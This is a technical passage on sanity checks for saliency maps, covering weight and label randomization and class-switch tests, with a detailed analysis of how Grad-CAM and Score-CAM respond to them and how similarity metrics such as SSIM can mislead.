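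To see how unrelated maps score, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photos with random noise, and all four average scores were within 0.002 of zero. Noise is an easy comparison, however, and smooth maps can score high without agreeing on anything important. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives an example from a medical image classifier, using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two maps treated as lists of numbers. After full randomization, the classifier's built-in map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps are also smooth and never negative, so cosine similarity is a poor choice for them.

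### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter test on networks of very different sizes. For ImageNet, they used a publicly available Inception v3. Its layers are grouped into blocks that apply filters of several sizes in parallel, so the researchers re-initialized the network block by block, in 17 stages from the logits to the first convolution. They used both the cascade and the version that randomizes each part separately.

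The small networks learned to classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing in the same format. One had two convolutional layers, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and the output layer. The other had only fully connected layers. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% test accuracy and the fully connected network reached 98.7%.

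The plain gradient maps changed when the weights did. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, no matter how many layers were random. They also stayed almost the same when any single layer was randomized.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed only part of this. They ran the top-down cascade on VGG-16 with 200 images, and the Guided Backpropagation map again stayed the same after they randomized the last layer. But they also confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for early layers. The finding that the maps are insensitive to later layers therefore still holds, but the claim that they never change does not. The bug may also have affected the 2018 study's bone-age comparison, which used a completely random network, although Sixt and colleagues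 mention only the ImageNet maps.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are harder to interpret because the metrics disagree. In Adebayo and colleagues' example photo of a junco, the bird is still recognizable in the maps after several blocks are randomized. The absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation reflect this similarity to the original maps, but the signed Spearman correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized.

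The multiplication by the input explains both findings. For gradient times input, the score of pixel $i$ is $E_i = x_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient. Its size and sign are

$$|E_i| = |x_i|\,|g_i|, \qquad \operatorname{sign}(E_i) = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$$

The factor $x_i$ comes from the image and stays the same however random the network is, so the map is zero wherever the image is zero and tends to have large scores where the image has large values. A random gradient still flips signs, so the signed correlation collapses.

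The effect can be very strong. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in a digit image are ink, the rest are exactly zero, and two networks have completely unrelated gradients. In both maps, the background pixels tie for the lowest absolute value, and every ink pixel ranks above them. The absolute Spearman correlation is therefore about 0.98, even though the order among the ink pixels is random. If the signs are random, the signed correlation is 0.

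Adebayo and colleagues tested the explanation by multiplying ImageNet photos by two very different random vectors, and the photo dominated both products. Integrated Gradients similarly multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) makes the same diagnosis and concludes that Integrated Gradients fails the sanity checks on images. Adebayo and colleagues don't use the word "fail" here and instead describe a conflict between visual inspection and the ranking. Whether the method passes depends on how the map will be used, because the signed scores respond to the weights, but a heatmap of their absolute values mostly shows the photo.

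### The label randomization test

A network with random weights has learned nothing from data. The label randomization test uses a network that has trained successfully but had nothing meaningful to learn about the classes:

1. Shuffle the labels across the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 2.
2. Train the same architecture on the shuffled set until it fits the labels.
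3. Compute maps for the same test images from this network and from the one trained on true labels.
4. Compare them with the same similarity scores.

The shuffled labels have no connection to the images' content, so the second network can only memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until accuracy on the training set passed 95%, while accuracy on the test set stayed at chance. The high training accuracy is essential because a network that hasn't fitted the shuffled labels is close to an untrained one, and comparing it with the original would largely repeat the parameter test.

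The two networks' maps would differ somewhat even if both had been trained on the correct labels, because networks with different seeds take different paths through training. Training an extra network on the correct labels with a new seed gives a baseline for this difference. If the shuffled-label maps differ from the originals no more than the extra network's maps do, the difference can't be attributed to the labels.

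The label test requires the training data and at least one more full training run, or two with the baseline. This takes little compute on MNIST, and Adebayo and colleagues ran the test only on their small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. For a large network, it can take as much compute as training the original classifier, and someone who has downloaded a classifier may not have its training data.

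The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could find them plausible. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores changed, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake these maps from the memorizing network for legitimate explanations. The black background contributes to this effect, but the researchers saw similar effects on Fashion-MNIST.

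### Switching the class

Sixt and colleagues also tried a random logit test, which needs no random weights. Using the same network and image, one computes a map for the true class and another for a randomly chosen class, then measures the SSIM between them. A map for "Persian cat" should differ from one for "King Charles spaniel". If the maps don't differ, they can't explain why the network predicted one class over the other.

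Several well-known methods failed. The SSIM was very close to 1 for Guided Backpropagation, some common versions of LRP and a number of related methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods in the comparison, including the plain gradient. Randomizing the weights divided the methods in the same way.

Their explanation for the LRP result involves only matrix multiplication. Each of LRP's backward steps amounts to multiplying by a matrix. Some versions keep only positive contributions, so none of these matrices has a negative entry. Multiplying many such matrices together tends to produce a matrix of the form $C = c\,\gamma^{T}$, for which

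$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{T}v) = \lambda c$$

Every starting vector $v$ gives the same pattern $c$ multiplied by a number $\lambda$. The class affects the map only through $v$, so it can change the map's strength but not its pattern. Rescaling the map for display removes the difference in strength too.

Multiplying repeatedly by a matrix with rows $(2/3, 1/3)$ and $(1/3, 2/3)$ shows how quickly different starting vectors converge. If one class starts at $(1, 0)$ and another at $(0, 1)$, one multiplication gives $(0.667, 0.333)$ and $(0.333, 0.667)$. After five, the results are $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$. Ordinary gradients use matrices with both positive and negative entries and don't converge this way. Neither does the version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input, so "LRP passes" or "LRP fails" is meaningless unless the version is specified. Guided Backpropagation has a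 different problem, caused by the extra ReLU it applies in the backward pass.

Sixt and colleagues point out that sign flips can hide a failure. For some versions of LRP, randomizing the last layer occasionally turned the whole map negative without changing its pattern. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and an inverted copy of it, and kept the higher SSIM.

The class-switch check requires one extra map per image, but the choice of class needs some care. If a photo contains only a tabby cat, the evidence for "tabby" and for "Persian cat" may well lie in the same place, so two faithful maps could look alike. A photo with both a cat and a dog makes a clearer test. Sixt and colleagues suggest that class insensitivity went unnoticed for so long partly because standard datasets show one kind of object per image. The check can't replace the parameter test, because it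 never changes the weights and so can't show whether the map depends on what the network learned in its earlier layers.

### Software

Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, and Xplique, another open-source library, both offer the parameter and class-switch tests. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists them as "Model Parameter Randomisation" and "Random Logit". Neither that list nor the randomization metrics in Xplique's *API* include a label test, so anyone who wants one has to shuffle the labels and train the second network themselves.

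The default settings are worth checking before one relies on a score. According to Xplique's *Model Randomization Metric*, the library by default re-initializes only the 25% of layers nearest the output, uses one seed and returns the average Spearman correlation. Users can choose a different stopping layer or start from the input. Xplique's *Random Logit Metric* uses SSIM to compare the map for the true class with the map for a random other class.

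According to the documentation, lower scores are better for both metrics. This is reasonable for distinguishing a map that changes from one that doesn't, but the scores shouldn't be used to rank methods, because Binder and colleagues (2022) showed that maps made of random noise do very well in top-down randomization.

Both libraries can compute common saliency maps, but implementations of Score-CAM differ so much that it is safer to test the exact code that will produce the maps in practice. Quantus' *Getting Started* explains how to supply a custom function that takes a model, images and classes and returns the maps. The function has to use the model it receives. Many CAM implementations attach a recorder to a particular network to capture its activations, and if the function keeps using the recorder attached to the original network, the maps won't change and the method will appear to fail.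 Running an edge detector through the same code is a quick check of the setup, because its similarity score should be exactly 1 at every stage. The network's logits should change as soon as the output layer is randomized.

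## What randomization can and cannot change in a CAM map

A CAM map is a weighted sum of activation maps, so we can predict much of how the parameter randomization test will affect it before running the test. The activation maps $A^k$ depend only on the target layer and the layers below it, so the layers above affect the map only through the weights $\alpha_k^c$. A top-down cascade therefore changes only $\alpha_k^c$ and leaves the activation maps unchanged until it reaches the target layer.

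On VGG-16, with the last convolutional layer as the target, the first three steps of the cascade re-initialize the fully connected layers, which changes only the channel weights in the CAM map. ResNet-50 has only one such step, because a single linear layer follows the average pooling. Wang and colleagues point out that Score-CAM can use any convolutional layer. With an earlier target layer, more steps of the cascade change only the channel weights.

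During these steps, the map can highlight only cells where at least one channel is nonzero, because a cell with every channel at zero scores zero under any weights. If all the channels are active on a dog and zero on the wall behind it, random weights cannot move the highlight to the wall. Within that limit, randomization should affect Grad-CAM and Score-CAM quite differently. The derivation comes next, followed by the experiments that test it.

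### Grad-CAM with a random head

The layers above the target layer are called the head. In the toy network, the head is the row of weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and the Grad-CAM map is $(2.125, 0.25, 0, 0.25)$. If re-initialization replaces that row with $(-1, 1.5, 0.5)$, the Grad-CAM weights become $(-0.25, 0.375, 0.125)$. The weighted sum is then $(-0.875, 0.125, 1.625, 0.25)$, which the ReLU turns into $(0, 0.125, 1.625, 0.25)$. The peak moves from cell 1 to cell 3, and the Spearman correlation with the original map is about −0.95.

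Random weights usually come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so the opposite head, $(1, -1.5, -0.5)$, is just as likely. It gives the map $(0.875, 0, 0, 0)$, whose correlation with the original is 0.82. In any network, flipping the sign of every weight in the output layer reverses the sign of every logit's gradient and therefore of the whole weighted sum. So before the ReLU, the signed rank correlation averages exactly zero over random heads. After the ReLU, the cancellation is only approximate, and the correlations of these two toy maps with the original average −0.07.

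Testing with a single random head therefore provides very little evidence about Grad-CAM. On a ResNet-50, all images explained for the same class also share one row of random weights, so 100 photos of juncos tested with one seed are closer to one random draw than to 100. This matters most for medical classifiers with only two or three classes. Using several seeds solves the problem, and using images from many classes helps.

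The map can also go blank, because *Grad-CAM* applies a ReLU to the weighted sum. In the toy network this happens whenever all three weights are negative, which is one draw in eight. With 2,048 channels, the weights will practically never all be negative, but the sum can still be negative in every cell. Let $a_i$ be the list of all channels' activations in cell $i$, and let $M_i$ be the weighted sum there before the ReLU. If the weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $M_i$ has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert a_i\rVert$, and the correlation between two cells is

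$$\mathrm{corr}(M_i, M_j) = \frac{a_i\cdot a_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a_j\rVert}$$

Activations are non-negative after a ReLU, so this correlation is never negative. If the same channels dominate everywhere in the image, the correlation is close to 1, and all cells tend to get the same sign. Nearly half of the random heads would then give a blank map, and the rest would show overall activity. In the toy network, cells 1 and 3 rely on different channels and have a correlation of only 0.06, so one can easily be bright while the other is dark.

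### Score-CAM with a random head

In most versions of Score-CAM the weights are always positive, so a random head can change their proportions but not their signs. If the head gives nearly the same score to every masked image, the weights are nearly equal and the map approaches the plain average of the activation maps. In the toy example that average is $(1.67, 0.67, 1.67, 0.67)$. Its rank correlation with the original Score-CAM map, $(2.91, 0.76, 0.60, 0.49)$, is about 0.45, and cell 1 still ties for the highest value.

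Whether the scores are nearly equal depends on the initialization. Suppose one linear layer follows the averaging, as in a ResNet, and let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the lists of channel averages for two masked images. If the layer's weights are random with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap between the two images' logits has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert$. If $\sigma$ is 0.01 and the lists are 20 apart, a typical gap is 0.2, and Algorithm 1 makes one Score-CAM weight only 1.22 times the other. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, a typical gap is 2 and the ratio is 7.4.

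The prediction fails when the logits are spread widely enough. For example, if the random head gives the three masked images logits of 0, 6 and 1, channel 2 gets 99% of the weight and the map is almost a copy of $A^2$.

| Method | Head | Map over cells 1 to 4 | Rank correlation with the trained map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | trained | 2.125, 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | random | 0, 0.125, 1.625, 0.25 | −0.95 |
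| Grad-CAM | same random head, signs flipped | 0.875, 0, 0, 0 | 0.82 |
| Score-CAM | trained | 2.91, 0.76, 0.60, 0.49 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | random, equal scores | 1.67, 0.67, 1.67, 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Score-CAM | random, widely spread scores | 0.02, 0.99, 3.97, 0.01 | 0.20 |

The effect of randomization also depends on the implementation. A literal implementation of Wang and colleagues' definition, which allows negative weights, should behave more like Grad-CAM. The map from the MATLAB version is already close to a plain average, so randomizing the head should hardly change it. In the case amirro1 reported, where every weight was 1, the map wouldn't change at all until the cascade reached the target layer. That would be a real failure because the map doesn't depend on the head, but the fault would be in the code, not in Score-CAM as Wang and colleagues describe it.

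### Experiments that bear on the derivation

*Poly-CAM* comes closest to a direct test, randomizing the layers of VGG-16 cumulatively from the output towards the input. One variant of its method weights each channel by the class probability of the masked image, as Score-CAM does, and none of the variants allows negative weights. The maps lost their class specificity soon after the output layer was randomized, while their other features faded gradually as the randomization moved towards the input. We would expect this order if randomization disrupts the channel weights first and the activation maps later.

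This is fairly weak support, though, because the evidence is a handful of pictures without similarity scores. The method also multiplies together maps from five layers, and the earliest layers keep their trained weights until near the end of the cascade, so some of the gradual fading would happen regardless of the channel weights.

*A Random CNN Sees Objects* (Cao and Wu, 2021) provides numbers from a study of whether an untrained network can locate objects. Cao and Wu summed the last layer's activation maps, kept the cells with above-average values, and drew a box around them. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together. Score-CAM's map approaches this plain sum as its weights become equal. For comparison, they ran the original CAM, whose weights have random signs in an untrained network. The table gives the percentage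 of correct boxes for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on CUB-200, a collection of bird photos.

| Map | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | CUB-200, trained | CUB-200, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of activation maps | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| CAM | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
| Box around the whole image | 38.8 | 38.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Randomizing every weight in the network barely hurt the plain sum, but it lowered CAM's score by 19 points on ImageNet and 24 on the bird photos. The bird photos are better evidence because a box around the whole image scores poorly on them. On ImageNet, CAM with random weights did worse than a baseline that ignores the image, as one would expect of a map that often highlights the background.

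Cao and Wu suspect that background tends to have little texture, and that stacked ReLUs tend to suppress activations in areas without texture. Replacing the ReLUs with the arctan function lowered the random network's plain-sum accuracy on ImageNet to 36.6%, and removing the last four of the five stages lowered it to 41.3%. Using Xavier initialization, which isn't designed for ReLUs, lowered it to 42.2%.

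This fits the derivation, but it doesn't measure similarity, because two maps can both locate the object and still rank the cells inside it differently. Cao and Wu also randomized the whole network at once, so the drop for CAM reflects both new weights and new activation maps. The effect also depends on the architecture. A random VGG-16 reached only 40.8% on ImageNet, two points better than the whole-image box. Still, a Score-CAM map may highlight the object in an untrained ResNet-50.

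### Why part of a faithful map should survive

It is tempting to treat any leftover similarity as a fault of the saliency method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a faithful map must stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. They write the network as

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ is the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and $g$ is the upper part with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some feature of the image, then $f$ can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful method has to give that feature a low score both before and after the randomization, and this shared pattern of low scores raises the similarity.

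They illustrate this with three photos and VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps. The surface of a lake, a patch of grass and bare skin stayed irrelevant every time. The outlines of a fish, of the fingers holding it and of a golf ball stayed visible. The maps also resembled LRP maps that explain the sum of the activations at layer 12, with no classifier on top. That sum is closely related to the plain average that Score-CAM approaches.

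The argument is sound, but strictly it covers only features that the lower layers don't respond to. Trained layers respond at least a little to most of an image, and the argument doesn't establish how much similarity those responses should produce.

Skip connections preserve more. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block's input also travels around the block and is added to its output. Randomizing a layer inside the block only affects the part of the signal that goes through it. Near a given image, the network's output then behaves roughly like

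$$\hat f(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$$

where only $A$ depends on the random weights. Binder and colleagues re-initialized single layers of a ResNet-34 and compared all 1,000 logits before and after for three photos. The old and new logits were clearly correlated. When they randomized a convolution in the last block, the LRP map hardly changed, because the larger part of it came through the skip connection. A map that had changed completely would have been wrong, since the network was still making much the same predictions.

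That example matters for CAM methods because the target layer of a ResNet is usually the output of the last block, after the addition. When a cascade reaches the target layer, the skip connection still adds trained activations to the sum. They disappear only as the randomization moves to earlier layers. The argument about logits doesn't apply to a top-down cascade, because it randomizes the output layer first, which destroys the old predictions even though much of the activation pattern remains.

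### Large activations keep dominating

Binder and colleagues' third reason applies without skip connections. Take one neuron whose inputs are non-negative and whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let $L$ be a group of strong inputs and $S$ a group of weak ones, such that every input in $L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every input in $S$. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total matches or exceeds it is at most

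$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{|L|}}$$

The formula is the tail of a Cauchy distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero. Each group's total is one of these variables, and its spread grows with the size of the inputs. For $K = 5$ and groups of equal size, $P$ is about 0.06. So an input five times stronger than another will usually contribute more, even though the weights don't depend on either input.

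Weak inputs generally outnumber strong ones, which raises the probability. If $L$ is the top 5% of activations and $S$ the bottom 50%, then $\gamma = \sqrt{10}$, and $K = 5$ gives 0.18. But the ratios in trained networks are often much larger than five. Binder and colleagues estimated $P$ from the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photos, and found rather low values. In some ResNet-50 layers $P$ was almost zero, because the bottom half of the activations were almost all zero.

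The theorem is about a single neuron, not saliency maps. To connect the two, Binder and colleagues prove that a larger positive contribution to a neuron gets a score at least as large in absolute value as a smaller one. They prove this for gradient times input, one version of LRP, and Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, but not for Grad-CAM or Score-CAM.

For Grad-CAM, the formula for $M_i$ gives a similar result. A cell's weighted sum has a spread proportional to $\lVert a_i\rVert$, so cells with large activations tend to get large sums, but the sign is random. In the toy example, the trained sum was $(2.125, 0.25, -0.875, 0.25)$ and the random one was $(-0.875, 0.125, 1.625, 0.25)$. Cells 1 and 3 have the largest absolute values in both, and the rank correlation of the absolute values is 0.74. The ReLU sets whichever of these two cells is negative to zero, so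 the rank correlation between the final maps is −0.95.

Score-CAM has no negative weights to suppress activations, so its maps should show the preserved activations much more clearly than Grad-CAM's. A lower similarity score for Grad-CAM after the first steps of a cascading randomization would result from the random signs of its weights and the ReLU, so it wouldn't be evidence that Grad-CAM reflects the trained network better.

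### Which order to use

Strong activations may survive a top-down cascade. Binder and colleagues suggest that bottom-up randomization could behave differently, because it removes the strongly activated features from the start. For a CAM method, all the activation maps then change at the first step.

On a ResNet-50, the two cascade orders almost completely separate the effects of Grad-CAM's channel weights and activation maps. The channel weights depend only on the output layer, so a bottom-up cascade changes only the activation maps until its last step. A top-down cascade changes only the channel weights in its first step. The two orders separate these effects less well for Score-CAM, because its weights depend on the whole network and change as soon as any layer does.

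Bottom-up randomization cannot replace top-down randomization. A plain average of the activation maps would easily pass a bottom-up test, even though it is the same for every class, and so would the faulty Score-CAM code that weights every channel equally. Only randomizing the head exposes that fault. Full randomization, the last step of both cascades, combines the effects of changing the activation maps and changing their weights, and Cao and Wu's results suggest that some resemblance to the original map may remain even then. The most informative short test of a CAM method therefore measures the change in the map twice, once after randomizing only the output layer and once after randomizing the whole network.

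Binder and colleagues also object to top-down randomization more generally. It produces a network that nobody would use, with trained features below and a meaningless classifier on top, and they don't see which practical property of a deployed model the test is supposed to measure. They accept Adebayo and colleagues' premise that changing the parameters should change the network's predictions and, in turn, the explanation, but they object to treating the amount of change as a measure of how good an explanation method is.

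If a CAM map still highlights the bird after the output layer has been randomized, it may be a fair description of the random network. The cells that cover the bird have the largest activations, so the random "junco" logit may well depend on them. But that logit now has no more to do with juncos than the "teapot" logit does, so the part of the map that survived can't explain why the trained network predicted "junco".

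Comparing a CAM map with the plain average of the activation maps gives a rough idea of how much of the map will stay the same when the head is randomized. The average takes one forward pass and no random weights. If a trained Score-CAM map has a rank correlation of 0.45 with the average, as in the toy example, a similarity of about 0.45 after randomizing the head would not be surprising. If the correlation is already 0.95, the trained map had little class-specific content, and switching the class on the trained network should barely change it either.

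## What the tests have found for Grad-CAM and Score-CAM

Researchers who have run the randomization tests on Grad-CAM generally report that it passes, though only some of them give numbers. Score-CAM has also been reported to pass, but only on the basis of a single figure from the researchers who proposed it.

### Grad-CAM in the 2018 study

Adebayo and colleagues name the plain gradient and Grad-CAM as the methods that pass their checks. They describe Grad-CAM under cascading randomization in one sentence, saying that its maps are sensitive to the weights. The evidence is in the figures, which show maps for images of a junco, a dog and some corn as more and more of Inception v3 is randomized, along with curves of the rank correlation with the original map.

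The appendix adds maps for the corn photo with one block randomized at a time, and similar curves for the small convolutional network. The authors say the single-layer results agree with the cascading ones, but they then discuss only gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the guided methods. They give no similarity value for Grad-CAM at any layer.

In the label randomization test, the Grad-CAM maps became "more disconnected" when the network was trained on shuffled labels. This result comes from the small convolutional networks, since Grad-CAM needs activation maps, which a fully connected network doesn't have. The change counts as a pass, but the study doesn't describe a baseline from a second network trained on the correct labels, so it is hard to know how much of the change the shuffled labels caused.

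One of the study's plots seems to contradict the verdict that Grad-CAM passes. According to the caption, the SSIM curves of Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM on Inception v3 are "clustered together at the top". By this score, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of the two guided methods, which fail and whose maps are described in the study as unchanged.

The bug that Sixt and colleagues confirmed in the 2018 code explains part of the clustering, because it kept the guided methods' maps identical once the cascading randomization reached the early layers. They don't report the same problem for Grad-CAM, so its high SSIM needs another explanation.

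### How a blurry map can get a high SSIM

Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and its last convolutional layers work on a grid of 8 by 8 cells. After upsampling, each cell of a Grad-CAM map is about 37 pixels wide. Adebayo and colleagues calculated SSIM in windows 5 pixels wide, so a window sees only a small piece of a smooth slope. The part of SSIM that compares contrast and pattern is

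$$\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

With the usual constant and maps scaled to run from −1 to 1, $c_2$ is 0.0036. If two neighbouring cells differ by 0.5, a large difference for a map whose highest value is 1, the variance within a 5-pixel window is only about 0.00036, a tenth of $c_2$. If the trained network's map rises to the right and the random network's map rises to the left, the covariance is −0.00036, but the expression is still 0.67. For two unrelated noisy maps with a standard deviation of 0.3, the expression would be about 0.02.

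The other part of SSIM compares average brightness. Grad-CAM's ReLU helps it here, because any window where both maps are zero gets a perfect score of 1. If the average is 0.5 in one map and 0.25 in the other, the brightness part is 0.80, so the window with opposite slopes would get a total of 0.54. The brightness part can also lower the score sharply, since it falls to about 0.002 where one map is at 0.5 and the other is blank.

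A high SSIM for Grad-CAM could therefore come from blur and shared blank areas or from a highlight that stayed in place, and the curve alone doesn't show which. The study's calibration doesn't help, because it compared noise with maps from the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which all score individual pixels. A better baseline for Grad-CAM would be the SSIM between its maps of two different photos. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise minimizes the expected absolute SSIM, so the noisy gradient maps had an advantage in this plot unrelated to the network's weights.

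SSIM and rank correlation can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Hidden Monotonicity* re-initialized the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, its own variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. The rank correlation with the original maps was between 0.999 and 1.000, but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. The pixel values had changed, but their order was almost the same. Someone using only SSIM might therefore have passed a method that ignores the top of the network.

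The rank correlations and the pictures are stronger evidence that Grad-CAM passes than the SSIM plot is that it fails. But the 2018 study does not establish how much a Grad-CAM map changes when only the output layer is randomized.

### Independent measurements of Grad-CAM

Valerio and Ticona (2026) provide the missing numbers in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*. They classified photographs of cattle as healthy or as showing one of the two diseases, using six pretrained networks as fixed feature extractors and training only a linear layer on top of each. They explained the three convolutional networks with Grad-CAM. The other three were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. For these, they multiplied gradients by activations at the input of the last block, a close counterpart of Grad-CAM.

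They set an upper and a lower reference point before interpreting the results. For the upper one, they split the 25 linear layers trained for each network into two halves and compared the maps from each half. The correlations were between 0.950 and 0.983, so retraining the linear layer hardly changes the map. For the lower one, they compared each map with the map of a different image of the same class. The 2018 SSIM plot lacks this kind of baseline, which includes whatever similarity comes from blur or from animals standing in the middle of the picture.

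Replacing the linear layer with random values reduced the correlation with the original maps to between 0.025 and 0.191 across the six networks, on 24 images. For two of the three convolutional networks, ResNet50-BiT and EfficientNetV2-M, the correlation fell below the lower reference point, meaning that their Grad-CAM maps were less correlated with the originals than the maps of other animals were.

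This agrees with the prediction that random heads give Grad-CAM's weights random signs and bring the average correlation close to zero. However, if each network received one random head, its 24 images amount to only about three independent draws, one per class. The agreement across different networks makes a chance result less likely.

Valerio and Ticona also ran a test on 12 images in which they randomized the networks block by block from the top. With only the last block randomized, the correlations were between −0.070 and 0.105. They describe this test as re-initializing the feature extractor but not the linear layer. For Grad-CAM, it therefore mainly changes the activation maps, while the first test changes only the channel weights. Grad-CAM responded strongly to both tests.

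Randomizing all of EfficientNetV2-M gave an empty map for 8 of the 12 images, and Valerio and Ticona treat the correlation as undefined for those images. The empty maps could come from Grad-CAM's ReLU or from a signal that died out in the random network.

These results don't establish that the maps mark signs of disease, because a Grad-CAM map that faithfully highlighted the background would have passed the same tests. In the same study, a simple classifier given each photo as a 4 by 4 grid of coloured blocks recognized 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases. No lesion is visible at that resolution, which means much of the task can be solved from how the photo was taken. Valerio and Ticona don't claim that the networks relied on such cues, and no veterinary specialist assessed the maps.

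*Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* ran a cascade on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 and reports that the SSIM of the Grad-CAM maps fell clearly. This differs from the 2018 plot, possibly because the networks and images were different. The random networks may also have produced blank or dim maps, which lower SSIM through its brightness part alone. The cascade covered only selected convolutional layers, so it gives little information about the classification layers above them. The paper concludes that the heatmaps are reliable, but a fall in SSIM is not enough to show this.

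*Hidden Monotonicity* tested neither Grad-CAM nor Score-CAM this way, but it did test LayerCAM, a related method that multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own cell and drops negative gradients. It randomized the three fully connected layers, so the activation maps stayed the same. LayerCAM's saliency maps partly kept their outlines but lost their ranking of the pixels. The rank correlation was 0.123 and the HOG correlation 0.688 at a layer midway through VGG-16, and 0.114 and 0.542 at a layer near the input.

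Like most versions of Score-CAM, LayerCAM has no negative weights, yet its rank correlation was low, so the signs of Score-CAM's weights may not be enough to predict its result. The comparison is loose, though, because LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight and can drop a cell entirely, while Score-CAM uses one weight for a whole channel.

### Score-CAM's single figure

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM with one figure, which shows the original maps in the first column and the maps after randomizing layers from the top in the following columns. They report no similarity score and no label randomization test. They conclude in the caption that "All three types of CAM pass the sanity check", meaning Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM.

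The maps in the figure visibly change, which supports a pass in a basic sense. The evidence is weakest for the first three steps of the cascade on VGG-16, the network Wang and colleagues used unless they stated otherwise. Those steps change only the channel weights, so Score-CAM's map may stay close to the plain average of the activation maps, and it is hard to judge by eye how much of the original map remains.

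Wang and colleagues also infer that Score-CAM maps "can reflect the quality" of the model because the maps are sensitive to its parameters. Sensitivity doesn't imply this, since random noise seeded with the network's weights would also change when the weights change.

The Score-CAM paper does offer some separate evidence on map quality. It shows Score-CAM maps from a VGG-16 before and after fine-tuning, with classification accuracies of 22.0% and 90.1%. The second map is more focused. The paper also reports that Score-CAM can locate objects well even when the network classifies badly, and that the maps become less noisy as accuracy improves.

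If the noise reliably decreased as accuracy rose, the map would give some information about how well the network had learned its task. But if the highlight already falls on the object at 22.0% accuracy, a well-placed Score-CAM highlight is poor evidence that the network has learned to tell the classes apart.

Score-CAM's good localization with a poor classifier may come largely from the activation maps. Cao and Wu found that the plain sum of these maps locates objects fairly well even in an untrained ResNet-50. A network "before fine-tuning" has presumably already been trained on other images, so its convolutional layers can respond to objects before its output layer fits the new classes.

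This is not a failed randomization test, however. Depending on the number of classes, 22.0% may be far above chance. A network that makes many mistakes can also still base its answers on the object, in which case a faithful map would highlight the object too. Randomizing the fine-tuned network's output layer and measuring how much the map changes would distinguish between the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a network may have converged if its Score-CAM maps stop changing during training. But the Score-CAM maps could also stop changing because the activation maps have settled, while the output layer is still learning. Validation accuracy is a more direct measure of convergence and takes much less computation than Score-CAM.

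### Switching the class

The evidence that Score-CAM responds to the chosen class is a little better. Wang and colleagues tested it on a photo of a dog and a cat, to which VGG-16 assigned a probability of 49.6% for "bull mastiff" and only 0.2% for "tiger cat", but the Score-CAM map for each class still highlighted the right animal.

The cat map can still be good despite such a low probability, because a mask that hides most of the dog can raise the cat's probability far above 0.2%.

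The result depends on the softmax. In Wang and colleagues' other photo of a dog and a cat, the dog map was correct whether the weights came from softmax outputs or raw logits, but with raw logits, the cat map covered both animals.

The toy network from earlier shows how this can happen. Its three masked images got logits of 3, 1 and 2, and Algorithm 1 gave cell 1 a score of 2.91 and cell 3 only 0.60. If all three logits were higher by 10, a softmax across channels would produce the same weights and so the same map. Raw logits would instead give nearly equal weights, in the ratio 13 to 11 to 12. With those weights scaled to add up to one, cell 1 gets 1.78 and cell 3 gets 1.56. The map is then close to the plain average of the activation maps, and the region that belongs to the other class is almost as bright as the correct one.

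Using raw logits in Score-CAM may therefore produce a map that hardly changes with the class, even though Wang and colleagues report good class discrimination for their own version. Their evidence is a few photos they selected, and they give no similarity score between the maps for the two classes. The test is worth repeating with the software one intends to use.

### Later methods and vision transformers

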